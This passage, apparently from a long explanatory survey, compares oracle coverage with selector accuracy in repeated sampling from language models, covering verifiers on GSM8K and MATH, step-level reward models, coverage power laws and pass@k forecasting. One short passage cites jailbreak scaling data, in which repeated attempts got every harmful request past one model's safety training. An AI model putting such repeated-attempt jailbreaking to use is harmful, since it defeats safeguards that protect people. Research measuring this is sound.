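| Verifier | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Oracle | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The verifier's estimate falls as lists get longer because the answer it scores highest is wrong, and a longer list is more likely to include that answer. Averaging such rows over all the questions in a benchmark gives both curves from one pool of graded answers. The gap between the curves at each list length is the shortfall.

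The verifier may give a right and a wrong answer the same score, and this happens often when the score is the number of tests passed. If d answers share a score and b answers score lower, Sarkar and Baichoo give the d answers a joint weight of [C(b + d, k) − C(b, k)] / C(n, k) and multiply it by the tied answers' average grade. This is equivalent to breaking the tie at random.

The estimates for long lists depend on very few answers. The top-scoring answer has weight k/n, so with n = 200 and k = 100 it counts for half of a problem's estimate, and the top two together count for about three quarters. At k = n, each problem's estimate is the grade of its top-scoring answer. The curve can look smooth for long lists even when the estimates are uncertain, because neighbouring points share nearly all their data.

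### Variation within and between questions

A benchmark score depends on which questions the benchmark includes and on which answers the generator happened to produce. Let p(x) be the chance that a selector returns a right answer to question x from a list of a given length, and let θ be the average of p(x) over the questions. If one picks a question at random and runs the selector once, the variance of the result, counted as 1 or 0, is θ(1 − θ). It splits into two parts:

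θ(1 − θ) = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x) across questions.

The average on the right is the variance within questions, which comes from sampling the answers. The other term is the variance between questions, which arises because some questions are harder than others. For single answers, θ(1 − θ) is 0.25 for both of Dragoi and colleagues' hypothetical models. This variance is entirely within questions for the model that has an even chance of solving each problem, and entirely between questions for the model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

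When estimating performance on HumanEval's 164 problems alone, the only relevant variance is within questions, and drawing more samples reduces it. Generalizing to all Python problems adds the variance between questions, which only more problems can reduce. If HumanEval were a random sample of Python problems, the standard error of Codex-S's 77.5% could be as large as 3.3 points. Selecting by log-probability gained 6.8 points, or about eleven problems.

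Sarkar and Baichoo measured how much of the variance lay between questions in 185 sets of stored answers with verifier scores, taken from data that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released. With lists of 64, it was about three quarters. A method that treats every selection as a draw from a random question therefore includes a lot of uncertainty that doesn't apply to a fixed list of questions.

### An error band for the whole curve

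People use these curves to decide how many samples to pay for. Somebody who picks the best of 64 points is likely to pick one that was partly lucky, and an ordinary 95% interval around that point doesn't account for how it was chosen. If the errors at the 64 points were independent, all 64 intervals would contain the true values only about 4% of the time. Errors at neighbouring points are closely related, so the real chance is higher, but still below 95%.

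A simultaneous band contains the whole true curve with a stated probability, so it remains valid however one chooses the point. It rules out as the best any list length whose upper limit is below another length's lower limit. The length with the highest lower limit falls short of the true best by at most the full width of the band. Precision matters because the curves are flat. In Sarkar and Baichoo's data, the median curve was within 1/32 (about three percentage points) of its highest value by a list length of 10.

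The bootstrap is a common shortcut that repeatedly resamples the answers already collected and measures how much the curve moves. It could be checked exactly here because the answers were drawn from stored sets whose true curves were known. A bootstrap band meant to contain the true curve 95% of the time missed it in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%. A band with exactly 95% coverage would be expected to miss about 46 times, so the excess is small and could partly be chance. The test also used enough answers for a much more cautious method, and a bootstrap on less data might do worse. The result shows that the bootstrap isn't guaranteed to achieve its stated coverage, but it doesn't show that the method is useless.

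Guaranteed bands require many more answers than unbiased estimates do. For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, one list of 64 answers per question (6,400 answers in total) gives an unbiased estimate of every point from 1 to 64. To guarantee all 64 points to within 1/32 at 95% confidence, a standard fixed design needs 30 such lists per question, or 192,000 answers. Sarkar and Baichoo's paired method needed 79,133.

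Their method draws two new lists for every question and checks whether the two selected answers are both right, both wrong, or different in correctness. If a question's chance of success is p, the two differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice the variance within that question. The number of disagreements thus measures the relevant variance directly. For a given list length, suppose the method has made m selections and seen D disagreements. In a simplified version with a constant λ between 0 and 1, which controls how strongly disagreements widen the band, the distance from the middle of the band to its edge is

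[ψ(λ)D + log(2K/α)] / (λm), where ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ.

K is the number of list lengths, 64 here, and α is the permitted chance of error, 0.0475 after the method reserves a little for a final check. If the selections never disagree, λ = 0.95 brings the distance down to 1/32 after about 270 selections, compared with the 3,000 that the fixed design makes at each list length. If every selection were a coin flip, even the best λ would need about 4,400, although the real method stops earlier, at a fixed final round. It also adjusts λ as it goes and stops drawing long lists once it has enough data on them.

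The saving is smaller when the paired method is compared with stronger methods. On the 185 stored sets, it typically used 74% as many answers as the best of three other guaranteed methods, though it used more on ten sets. At a coarser precision of 1/16, it used more on every set, because its first two rounds alone required more answers than the alternative. Its bands contained the true curve in all 3,255 runs, which suggests that they are wider than 95% confidence requires. The saving in money was also small because the MMLU-Pro answers were cheap. The paired method cost $1.91 and the fixed design $4.61. The difference would matter more for long programs or agents whose attempts cost a dollar each.

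The MMLU-Pro experiment also repeated the Codex comparison with a 2026 model, gpt-6-luna. Coverage rose from 73.6% with one answer to 96.0% with 64, but choosing by average log-probability raised accuracy to only 76.7%, a gain of about 14% of the headroom. A majority vote reached 78.7%, a gain of about 23%. The bands show, with at least 90% confidence, that the oracle beat the log-probability selector by more than 12 points at 64 answers. Some of that gap probably comes from lucky guesses at the right letter.

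### Reranking ten programs in 2025

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a better signal inside the generator. They showed a model pairs of right and wrong programs for the same task and recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, at the end of each program. They extracted the main direction of variation from the differences within pairs, then scored new programs by how far their hidden states lay along that direction. They needed only 15 pairs to fit the direction and another 15 to choose which layer of the model to use.

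They tested the method on 121 HumanEval tasks, after excluding those that small models rarely failed. Each generator wrote ten programs per task at temperature 1, and the baseline was a single program at temperature 0.2. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen2.5-Coder.

| | Mistral | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Single program, temperature 0.2 | 34.7 | 85.1 |
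| Random pick from the ten | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Highest average log-probability | 33.9 | 80.2 |
| Best hidden-state score | 41.3 | 85.1 |
| Oracle | 67.8 | 95.9 |

For Mistral, the hidden-state score recovered about 20% of the headroom above the single program. For Qwen, it recovered about 66% of the headroom above a random pick but none of the headroom above the single program. The higher temperature made Qwen's programs more varied but much less accurate, so selection only brought accuracy back to that of the single low-temperature program. Including that program among the ten might have given the selector a better set to choose from.

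These gains are also uncertain. Mistral solved eight more tasks than it did with the single program, and few of the comparisons in the paper were statistically significant. Ribeiro and Devanbu fitted the score on three sets of example programs, and the table shows the best result for each model. With examples from MBPP+, a set of beginner-level problems, Qwen's accuracy fell to 28.1%, far below that of a random pick. A third generator, CodeLlama, solved 39.7% of the tasks when programs were chosen by average log-probability and 35.5% when they were chosen by the best hidden-state score. On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, a fourth generator, OpenCoder, solved 8.4% of the tasks with the best hidden-state score, compared with 11.4% with a single low-temperature program.

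## GSM8K: the first trained verifiers for language-model answers

OpenAI chose among Codex's programs by using the probabilities Codex assigned to them or by running a few example tests. School mathematics problems come with no such tests, so Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a second language model to judge solutions. Another group was trying a similar method on mathematics at the same time.

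Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. In one problem, a kennel must feed three German Shepherds that eat 5 kg a day each and two bulldogs that eat 3 kg a day each, and the task is to find how much food it needs for a week. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained on GSM8K answered 56 kg instead of 147 kg. It had multiplied 5 and 3 by seven days but left out the number of dogs. When the same model wrote many solutions and a verifier chose one, the chosen answer was correct.

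### How the verifier learned and chose

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on the worked solutions for two epochs, or passes through the data. The resulting generator then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions. The verifier started as a copy of the generator, and they trained it for one epoch to predict these labels.

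For each test problem, the system sampled 100 solutions from the generator at temperature 0.7 and returned the one the verifier scored highest. The baseline model was fine-tuned for 20 epochs and gave a single answer at temperature 0.

After every token of a solution, the verifier estimated the chance that the final answer would be right. A version that gave only one estimate, at the end, learned faster at first but soon overfitted, picking up details of the training examples that didn't help on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that estimating after every token leads the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. With too few training problems, a verifier brought no benefit.

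With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The paper plots most solve rates without stating the numbers, but it gives 20.6% for the fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% on a test and that a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same problems. It also reported that the system was nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3.

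Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, repeated the method with much smaller models and reported exact results for each size. They trained generators on 12.3 million synthetic problems to write Python solutions, then trained verifiers with the original GSM8K training set. Each verifier chose among 48 candidates.

| Parameters in generator and in verifier | Single answer | Chosen by verifier | Gain in points |
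|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 63.1% | 68.9% | 5.8 |
| 350 million | 65.9% | 71.3% | 5.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 68.2% | 81.5% | 13.3 |

An earlier, weaker version of the largest generator reached 94% coverage with 32 samples. The final version's coverage with 48 samples was probably higher, so its verifier recovered at most about half of the headroom.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They thought this might be because the verifier relies on rough cues instead of checking each solution thoroughly. Liu and colleagues suggest enlarging the verifier first, because going from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters in the verifier added 7.2 points, while enlarging the generator added only 5.1. But the 5.1 points are the gain in single-answer accuracy, which leaves out any extra coverage that a larger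 generator would have given a verifier.

### Why accuracy fell after 400 candidates

The 6-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy rose until it had about 400 candidates per problem, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which eventually outweighs the benefit of more candidates. This is an early example of overoptimization in language models.

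Suppose that 5% of a generator's solutions to a problem are correct, and that 0.1% are wrong but get a higher score from the verifier than any correct solution. A sample of 100 solutions has a 99.4% chance of including a correct one and a 9.5% chance of including one of these high-scoring wrong ones. With 3,200 solutions, the chance of including a correct one can hardly improve, while the chance of including a high-scoring wrong one rises to 96%.

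Cobbe and colleagues addressed this by taking a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top thirty of 3,200. In the example, about three of the 3,200 solutions are wrong but score highly, and the other 27 in the vote would outnumber them if most were right. Voting can't help if the verifier consistently gives one common mistake the highest scores. Most of the experiments used 100 candidates, which captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

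### Training the generator for longer can lower the bound

The generator was trained for only two epochs because more training would have made its solutions too similar. Over 100 epochs, the 6-billion-parameter model's single-answer accuracy rose almost steadily, but its coverage with 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Repeated training on the same problems had made the model overconfident, so its samples contained fewer distinct solutions.

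Average single-sample accuracy can rise while coverage falls only if the model improves on some problems and gets worse on others. On any one problem, a higher chance of success always means higher coverage. But if a model's chances of solving two problems change from 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.001, its average single-sample accuracy rises from 10% to 15%, while its coverage with 100 samples falls from almost 100% to 55%.

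Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on MATH in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems to give answers without reasoning and tested it on 500 others. The last column shows the headroom for a selector choosing among 256 samples.

| Epochs | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | Headroom at 256, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
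| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 60.8 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 59.2 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 48.0 |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 37.1 |

The headroom shrinks because the baseline rises while the oracle bound falls. A selector can therefore recover a larger share of the headroom and still answer fewer problems correctly. For example, a selector that scored 30% after the fourth epoch would have recovered 61% of the headroom, while one that scored 35% after the first epoch would have recovered 50%.

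A verifier probably could not have recovered all of the lost headroom, because a model that answers without reasoning can reach many right answers by guessing, much as Yona and colleagues' list of stock answers did. As a model becomes more confident, it makes fewer different guesses. This lowers coverage but removes few right answers that a verifier could have identified.

The usual training objective raises the log-probability of each reference answer. Chen, Raventós and colleagues instead raised the logarithm of coverage at a chosen N, which multiplies the usual training signal by

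Np(1 − p)^(N − 1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N],

where p is the model's current chance of giving that answer. With N = 100, an answer that the model gives one time in a thousand keeps 95% of the usual signal, while one that it gives one time in twenty keeps only 3%. Training therefore concentrates on problems that a hundred samples would probably miss. The change improved coverage on MATH and on a benchmark of formal proofs. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the same objective as one case of a method for matching training to the way a model will later be used.

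### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A final-answer label gives a solution full credit if its answer is correct, even if the reasoning is wrong. For example, a solution that squares 2 when it should double it still gets 4. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some of their training labels were wrong in this way. A verifier trained on such labels learns to accept bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

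Grading by final answer can also make a good verifier look bad. In one example from the paper, the verifier gave a low score to a solution that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. That low score counts as a mistake under final-answer grading, although a teacher might well have agreed with it.

### Verifiers that grade each step

An outcome reward model, such as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, learns only from whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from a label on each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on MATH, using verifiers and a generator that OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-4's base model. Earlier work had found little difference between the two kinds of reward model on school mathematics.

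People labelled each step of the generator's solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most solutions with obvious errors would have done little to improve the verifier, so Lightman and colleagues mainly chose solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their best process reward model so far. They also trained on 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems and kept the other 500 for testing.

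The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and its score for a solution is the product of these probabilities. One doubtful step can therefore give a long solution a low score. Length alone can also lower the score, since twenty steps at 0.95 each give only 0.36.

With 1,860 candidates per problem, the process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process model's lead widened as the number of candidates grew. The oracle can't score above 100%, so the process model fell short of it by at most 21.8 points.

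However, the two verifiers had different training data. The outcome model was trained on 100 random samples per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the process model, whose training solutions were selected to favour convincing mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, with the large process model replacing the human labellers. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large model's judgement of each step, its judgement of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer.

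Verifiers trained on step labels did best, followed by those trained on the large model's judgements of whole solutions, then those trained on final-answer checks. Whole-solution judgements probably beat final-answer checks because the large model rejects solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The further gain from step labels suggests that marking the first mistake also helps. This comparison is cleaner than the large comparison, but it relies on one model's judgements in place of people's.

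The large process model also scored highest on 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. With 100 candidates per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The outcome model beat the vote only on the competition questions and did worse than the vote on the other three subjects.

Human step labels are expensive, so many later projects produce them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the common method, in which a model continues a partial solution several times and the solution's last step is scored by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. These labels again depend on final answers. A correct step in a very hard problem may get a low score because the model rarely finishes from there, and a wrong step may get a high one if the model often corrects it later. Other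 verifiers write out an analysis before giving a judgement, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers both these and step labels.

Evidence since 2024 doesn't show that a step-level verifier is always the better choice. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *SAPO* (2026) reports that, in tests with a half-billion-parameter generator, every verifier it compared became worse at best-of-N selection after several rounds of training.

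### When the verifier steers the writing

A verifier that scores individual steps can also guide the generator before a solution is finished. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests a search in which the generator proposes several next steps, the verifier keeps the partial solutions it scores highest, and the generator continues only from those. The oracle bound for solutions sampled without the verifier's guidance doesn't apply to this search. The solutions it produces have their own bound, which may be higher or lower.

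Yu and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter generators to compare the coverage of solutions steered by a process reward model with that of the same number of ordinary samples. On GSM8K, steering raised accuracy by over 20 percentage points when only one solution was generated, but the advantage was gone at 16 solutions. At 32 solutions, coverage with steering was about 5 points lower than with ordinary sampling on GSM8K and nearly 30 points lower on MATH.

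In a search guided by estimates of eventual success, between 77% and 89% of failures occurred because the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still have led to a right answer. In the other failures, the generator hadn't produced a usable step. A verifier that only ranks finished solutions can also choose wrongly, but any right solutions remain on the list, where a vote or a better verifier could still select them.

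The comparison favors steering because the search drew eight possible next steps for each solution it kept, so a steered solution took much more computation to produce than an ordinary sample. But it also favors ordinary sampling, because coverage assumes that an oracle chooses among the samples at the end. An imperfect verifier picking one of 32 finished solutions would lose some of that advantage.

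## Thousands of samples per problem: coverage rises, selection levels off

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier chose less well once it had more than about 400 candidates per problem. Coverage cannot fall as the number of candidates grows, and in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how far it rises with up to 10,000 samples. They used 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 140 programming problems from CodeContests, and 130 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The main generators for these problems were the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.

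Brown and colleagues' fifth task was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects on GitHub. Each attempt is a whole session in which the model searches a code repository and edits a file, so they stopped at 250 attempts per issue. With the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

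The 56% is an oracle score, because the same tests picked out the successful attempts and graded them. The 43% system had to submit one answer without that help, as would anyone fixing a new bug. DeepSeek has the same advantage in the paper's cost comparison. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

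GSM8K and MATH have no tests that a selector could run, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by best-of-N with a reward model called ArmoRM, and by a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. On MATH, the smaller Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the accuracy of the selector that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples according to the paper's main text, or several hundred according to its abstract.

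*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the released samples and found that a single sample from this model is right 27% of the time. Given that baseline, the selector that improved most recovered about 24% of the headroom with 100 samples and 20% with 10,000. It got slightly more problems right with 10,000 samples, but the oracle bound rose much faster.

### Why coverage follows a power law

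Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes most of their coverage curves:

coverage ≈ exp(−A·k^(−r)),

where k is the number of samples and A and r are positive numbers fitted to each curve. Under this law, every tenfold increase in k multiplies −ln(coverage) by the same factor. When coverage is close to 1, −ln(coverage) nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of k.

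The table compares the law with the smaller Llama's MATH results. One figure comes from Singh and Singh's *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), which used the same samples, and the others come from Brown and colleagues and from Iyengar. The last column shows the law's values when A and r are chosen to match the first and third rows, which gives A = 1.31 and r = 0.42.

| Samples | Measured coverage | −ln(coverage) | Coverage by the law |
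|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.31 | 27% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.49 | 61% |
| 100 | 82.9% | 0.19 | 82.9% |
| 1,000 | 93.3% | 0.07 | 93.1% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 0.016 | 97.3% |

The forecast for 1,000 samples is almost exact, while the one for 10,000 is about a point too low. Results on any finite benchmark must eventually depart from the power law, because once there are enough samples to solve even the hardest solvable problem, the remaining failures disappear exponentially. By 10,000 samples, only two of these 128 problems were unsolved.

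The power law is surprising because no single problem follows one. If a sample succeeds with chance p, the chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. If every MATH problem had a 27% chance, ten samples would have covered 96% of them instead of 61%. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that failure rates on individual problems fall exponentially, and traced the power law to the number of problems with success chances near zero.

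A Beta distribution makes the mechanism easy to follow. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). The smaller a is, the more problems have tiny success chances. Averaging (1 − p)^k over the distribution gives the expected share of unsolved problems,

B(a, b + k) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the integral of p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. This ratio equals a product of k factors:

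b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next sample fails on a problem where all the earlier ones failed. After j failures, the next sample succeeds with probability a/(a + b + j), which shrinks as j grows because the easier problems have already been solved. The logarithm of the product is roughly −a times the sum of 1/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. That sum grows like ln k, so the unsolved share falls like k^(−a).

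If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then a = b = 1 and the product is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × k/(k + 1), which simplifies to 1/(k + 1). Coverage is therefore k/(k + 1). Ten samples leave 9.1% of the problems unsolved, compared with 0.1% if every problem had a success chance of one half.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that when the number of samples per problem, k, is large, the share of problems left unsolved depends only on how the distribution of per-problem success chances, p, behaves near zero. If the density there behaves like p^(r−1), the unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−r), and under mild conditions the converse is also true. This is because the problems still unsolved after k samples are mostly those with success chances below about 1/k, and the share of the benchmark below that threshold shrinks as k^(−r).

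Coverage rises faster when few problems are nearly impossible for the model. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts the proof to show that the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k if the density of per-attempt success rates vanishes quickly enough near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in data on jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Most models they examined followed a power law as the number of attempts grew, but Llama 3 8B did not, because every harmful request succeeded within the attempts allowed.

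When r is less than 1, the average number of samples needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, since a few very hard problems dominate the average. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) describes this case as the more common one for language models. With r = 0.42, halving the unsolved share takes about five times as many samples. The paper proves that, with many problems and a fixed total budget, one should attempt each unsolved problem once in turn instead of working on one until it is solved.

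Brown and colleagues also found that models from one family have coverage curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. Switching to a larger model is then roughly equivalent to multiplying the number of samples by a constant. This would happen if the larger model multiplied every small success chance p by the same factor s, because (1 − sp)^k is close to (1 − p)^(sk) when p is small. For the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama had higher coverage than the larger one on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean proofs, though usually not on CodeContests. But the smaller model's lists are longer and a smaller share of their answers are right, which is more of a problem for a real selector than for an oracle.

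### Forecasting coverage beyond the samples drawn

The unbiased estimator from the HumanEval paper only works up to the number of samples drawn per problem, so a team with 50 samples per problem needs a statistical model to forecast coverage at 1,000. A common shortcut is to plot coverage against k, the number of samples, on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give four reasons this can go wrong.

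Two of them are statistical. All the points on the curve come from the same samples, and for a single problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one list length determines all the others. Ordinary regression nevertheless treats the points as independent. It also treats them as equally noisy, although the noise varies from point to point.

The other two concern the shape of the curve, which may not be a power law, or may become one only with more samples than were measured. Suppose that the share of problems unsolved after k samples is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The first term dominates when k is small, and the second when k is large. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 10 samples predicts that 0.18% of problems will remain unsolved at 1,000. The true figure is 1.3%, about seven times as much.

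Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem, choosing the a and b that make the observed counts most likely. They then calculate coverage at any k from the formula above. They also draw more samples on hard problems, because knowing whether an easy problem has a success chance of 0.25 or 0.75 hardly affects the forecast at 1,000 samples. To do this, they always sample next from a problem with the fewest successes so far.

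On mathematics, code and jailbreak data with 10,000 recorded samples per problem, their forecasts were more accurate than those of the earlier methods they tested. The straight-line fit often predicted coverage above 100%. However, their formula for that fit makes coverage itself proportional to a power of k, unlike Brown and colleagues' law, which can never exceed 100%. Iyengar tested that law on MATH and CodeContests, using 32 samples per problem to forecast coverage at up to 8,192. Its average error was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a Beta fit.

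A forecast of coverage can fit the available counts well and still be wrong, as Dragoi and colleagues show with two hypothetical models. One solves every problem half the time, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one sample per problem, the two models produce the same data, however many problems the benchmark has, but with two samples their coverage is 75% and 50%, respectively. Singh and Singh prove more generally that counts from n samples per problem determine average coverage for up to n samples but, except in special cases, leave a range of possible values for more than n. Adding problems makes the counts more precise but doesn't eliminate that range.

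They calculated the range for 1,000 samples on four of Brown and colleagues' datasets, treating the success rates over 10,000 samples as the true ones.

| Generator and benchmark | Actual coverage at 1,000 | Range from 16 samples | Range from 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5–100.0% | 96.8–96.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
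| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

Sixty-four samples look sufficient in all four cases, but these ranges assume that the distribution of counts is known exactly, which would require infinitely many problems. With about 130 problems, the uncertainty is larger. For the smaller Llama on MATH, a deliberately crude interval based only on how many problems had no success in 16 samples typically ran from 58% to nearly 100%. This kind of interval is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

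The Beta fit can be inaccurate even when the range is narrow. In the GSM8K data, one problem had 13 right answers in 10,000 samples, and every other problem had a success rate above 20%. A Beta curve cannot represent one isolated hard problem, so its forecast of the unsolved share was about 200 times too low. The error in coverage is only 0.2 percentage points, which hardly affects a headroom calculation but would matter a great deal in estimating how often a rare and dangerous behaviour appears.

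A small sample also can't show whether a problem with no successes is hard or impossible. A Beta distribution gives no weight to a success chance of exactly zero, so its coverage forecasts always approach 100% as the number of samples grows.

### How lucky guesses loosen the bound

If a question has m equally likely options and the generator guesses at random, N guesses include the right one with probability

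1 − (1 − 1/m)^N.

Sixteen guesses at a four-option question thus give an oracle score of 99%, although each guess is right only 25% of the time. A selector that cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones gains none of those 74 points. If a generator always answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses the rest, its single-answer accuracy is 70% and its oracle score with sixteen samples is 99.6%. A majority vote still gets about 70%, because it does no better than chance on the guessed questions.

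On a ten-option question, 16 random guesses have an 81% chance of including the correct answer, and 64 have a 99.9% chance. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so 64 random guesses per question would have beaten the 96.0% coverage that gpt-6-luna reached with 64 answers in Sarkar and Baichoo's experiment. The model repeats the same wrong answers to some questions, while random guessing eventually picks every option.

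Free-form answers are harder to guess, but 10,000 random guesses among a thousand equally likely numbers would almost certainly include the right one. Pythia-160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of Brown and colleagues' MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Yona and colleagues' fixed list of 1,000 common answers covered 73% of MATH, so much of that 57% could be lucky guesses. On CodeContests, where a guess would have to be a working program, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 samples. Another reason may be that these models had seen too little code in training, as Brown and colleagues suspect.

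Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama's GSM8K solutions that matched the reference answer to check whether their reasoning was sound. They took three solutions from each of 35 problems and grouped the problems by how often the model got them right.

| Share of samples that were right | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
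| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning was sound in 96 of the 105 solutions, so a verifier that reads solutions usually has sound reasoning to detect, even when right answers are uncommon. But the hardest group contains only four usable problems, and GSM8K is easy for this model, which solved 84 of the 128 problems more than three quarters of the time. The share of lucky answers probably depends on how far a problem exceeds the generator's ability, which would explain why Yona and colleagues found so many from the much weaker Pythia-12B. The last few points of MATH coverage also come from the hardest problems.

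The remaining three solutions were for a problem about betting on horse races. Its reference answer is an average loss of $3, but the correct figure is $3.50. The larger Llama never gave the reference answer in 10,000 samples, so the oracle counted the problem as unsolved. The smaller Llama sometimes made an error that led to $3, and the oracle counted those answers as correct.

### Why a majority vote levels off

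Because a majority vote settles on the generator's most common answer, it can miss right answers that coverage counts, as three imaginary problems show.

| Samples with the right answer | Samples with the most common wrong answer | Coverage, 100 samples | Majority vote, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% | 0% |

On the first problem, the vote recovers all 40 points of headroom. On the second, it does worse than a single sample, which is right 30% of the time. The third problem has the most headroom, 85 points, and the vote recovers none of it. A long list of samples always offers the most headroom on problems where the right answer is rare, and some wrong answer is usually more common there.

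Voting still helps on average when there are more problems of the first kind than of the second. Iyengar puts the smaller Llama's majority-vote accuracy on MATH at about 43%, up from 27% for a single sample. On another 55% of the problems, the right answer appeared among the 10,000 samples but was not the most common one.

The vote's accuracy levels off early because, for most problems, a hundred samples are enough to settle which answer is most common. If the generator gives one answer 40% of the time and its nearest rival 30%, a vote among 100 samples picks the more common answer nearly nine times in ten. More samples matter only for problems where the top two answers are closer than that. Coverage keeps rising because a problem counts as covered once any sample is right.

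This explanation doesn't apply to best-of-N with a reward model, which can in principle pick out an answer that appears only once. ArmoRM levelled off because it failed to score rare right answers above the many wrong ones. A better verifier might keep improving with more samples. Lightman and colleagues' step-level verifier did so relative to a majority vote, although with a different generator and a much larger training effort. Brown and colleagues' result applies to the selectors they tried, and of those, only the majority vote is bound to level off because of how it works.

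### Newer models and agents

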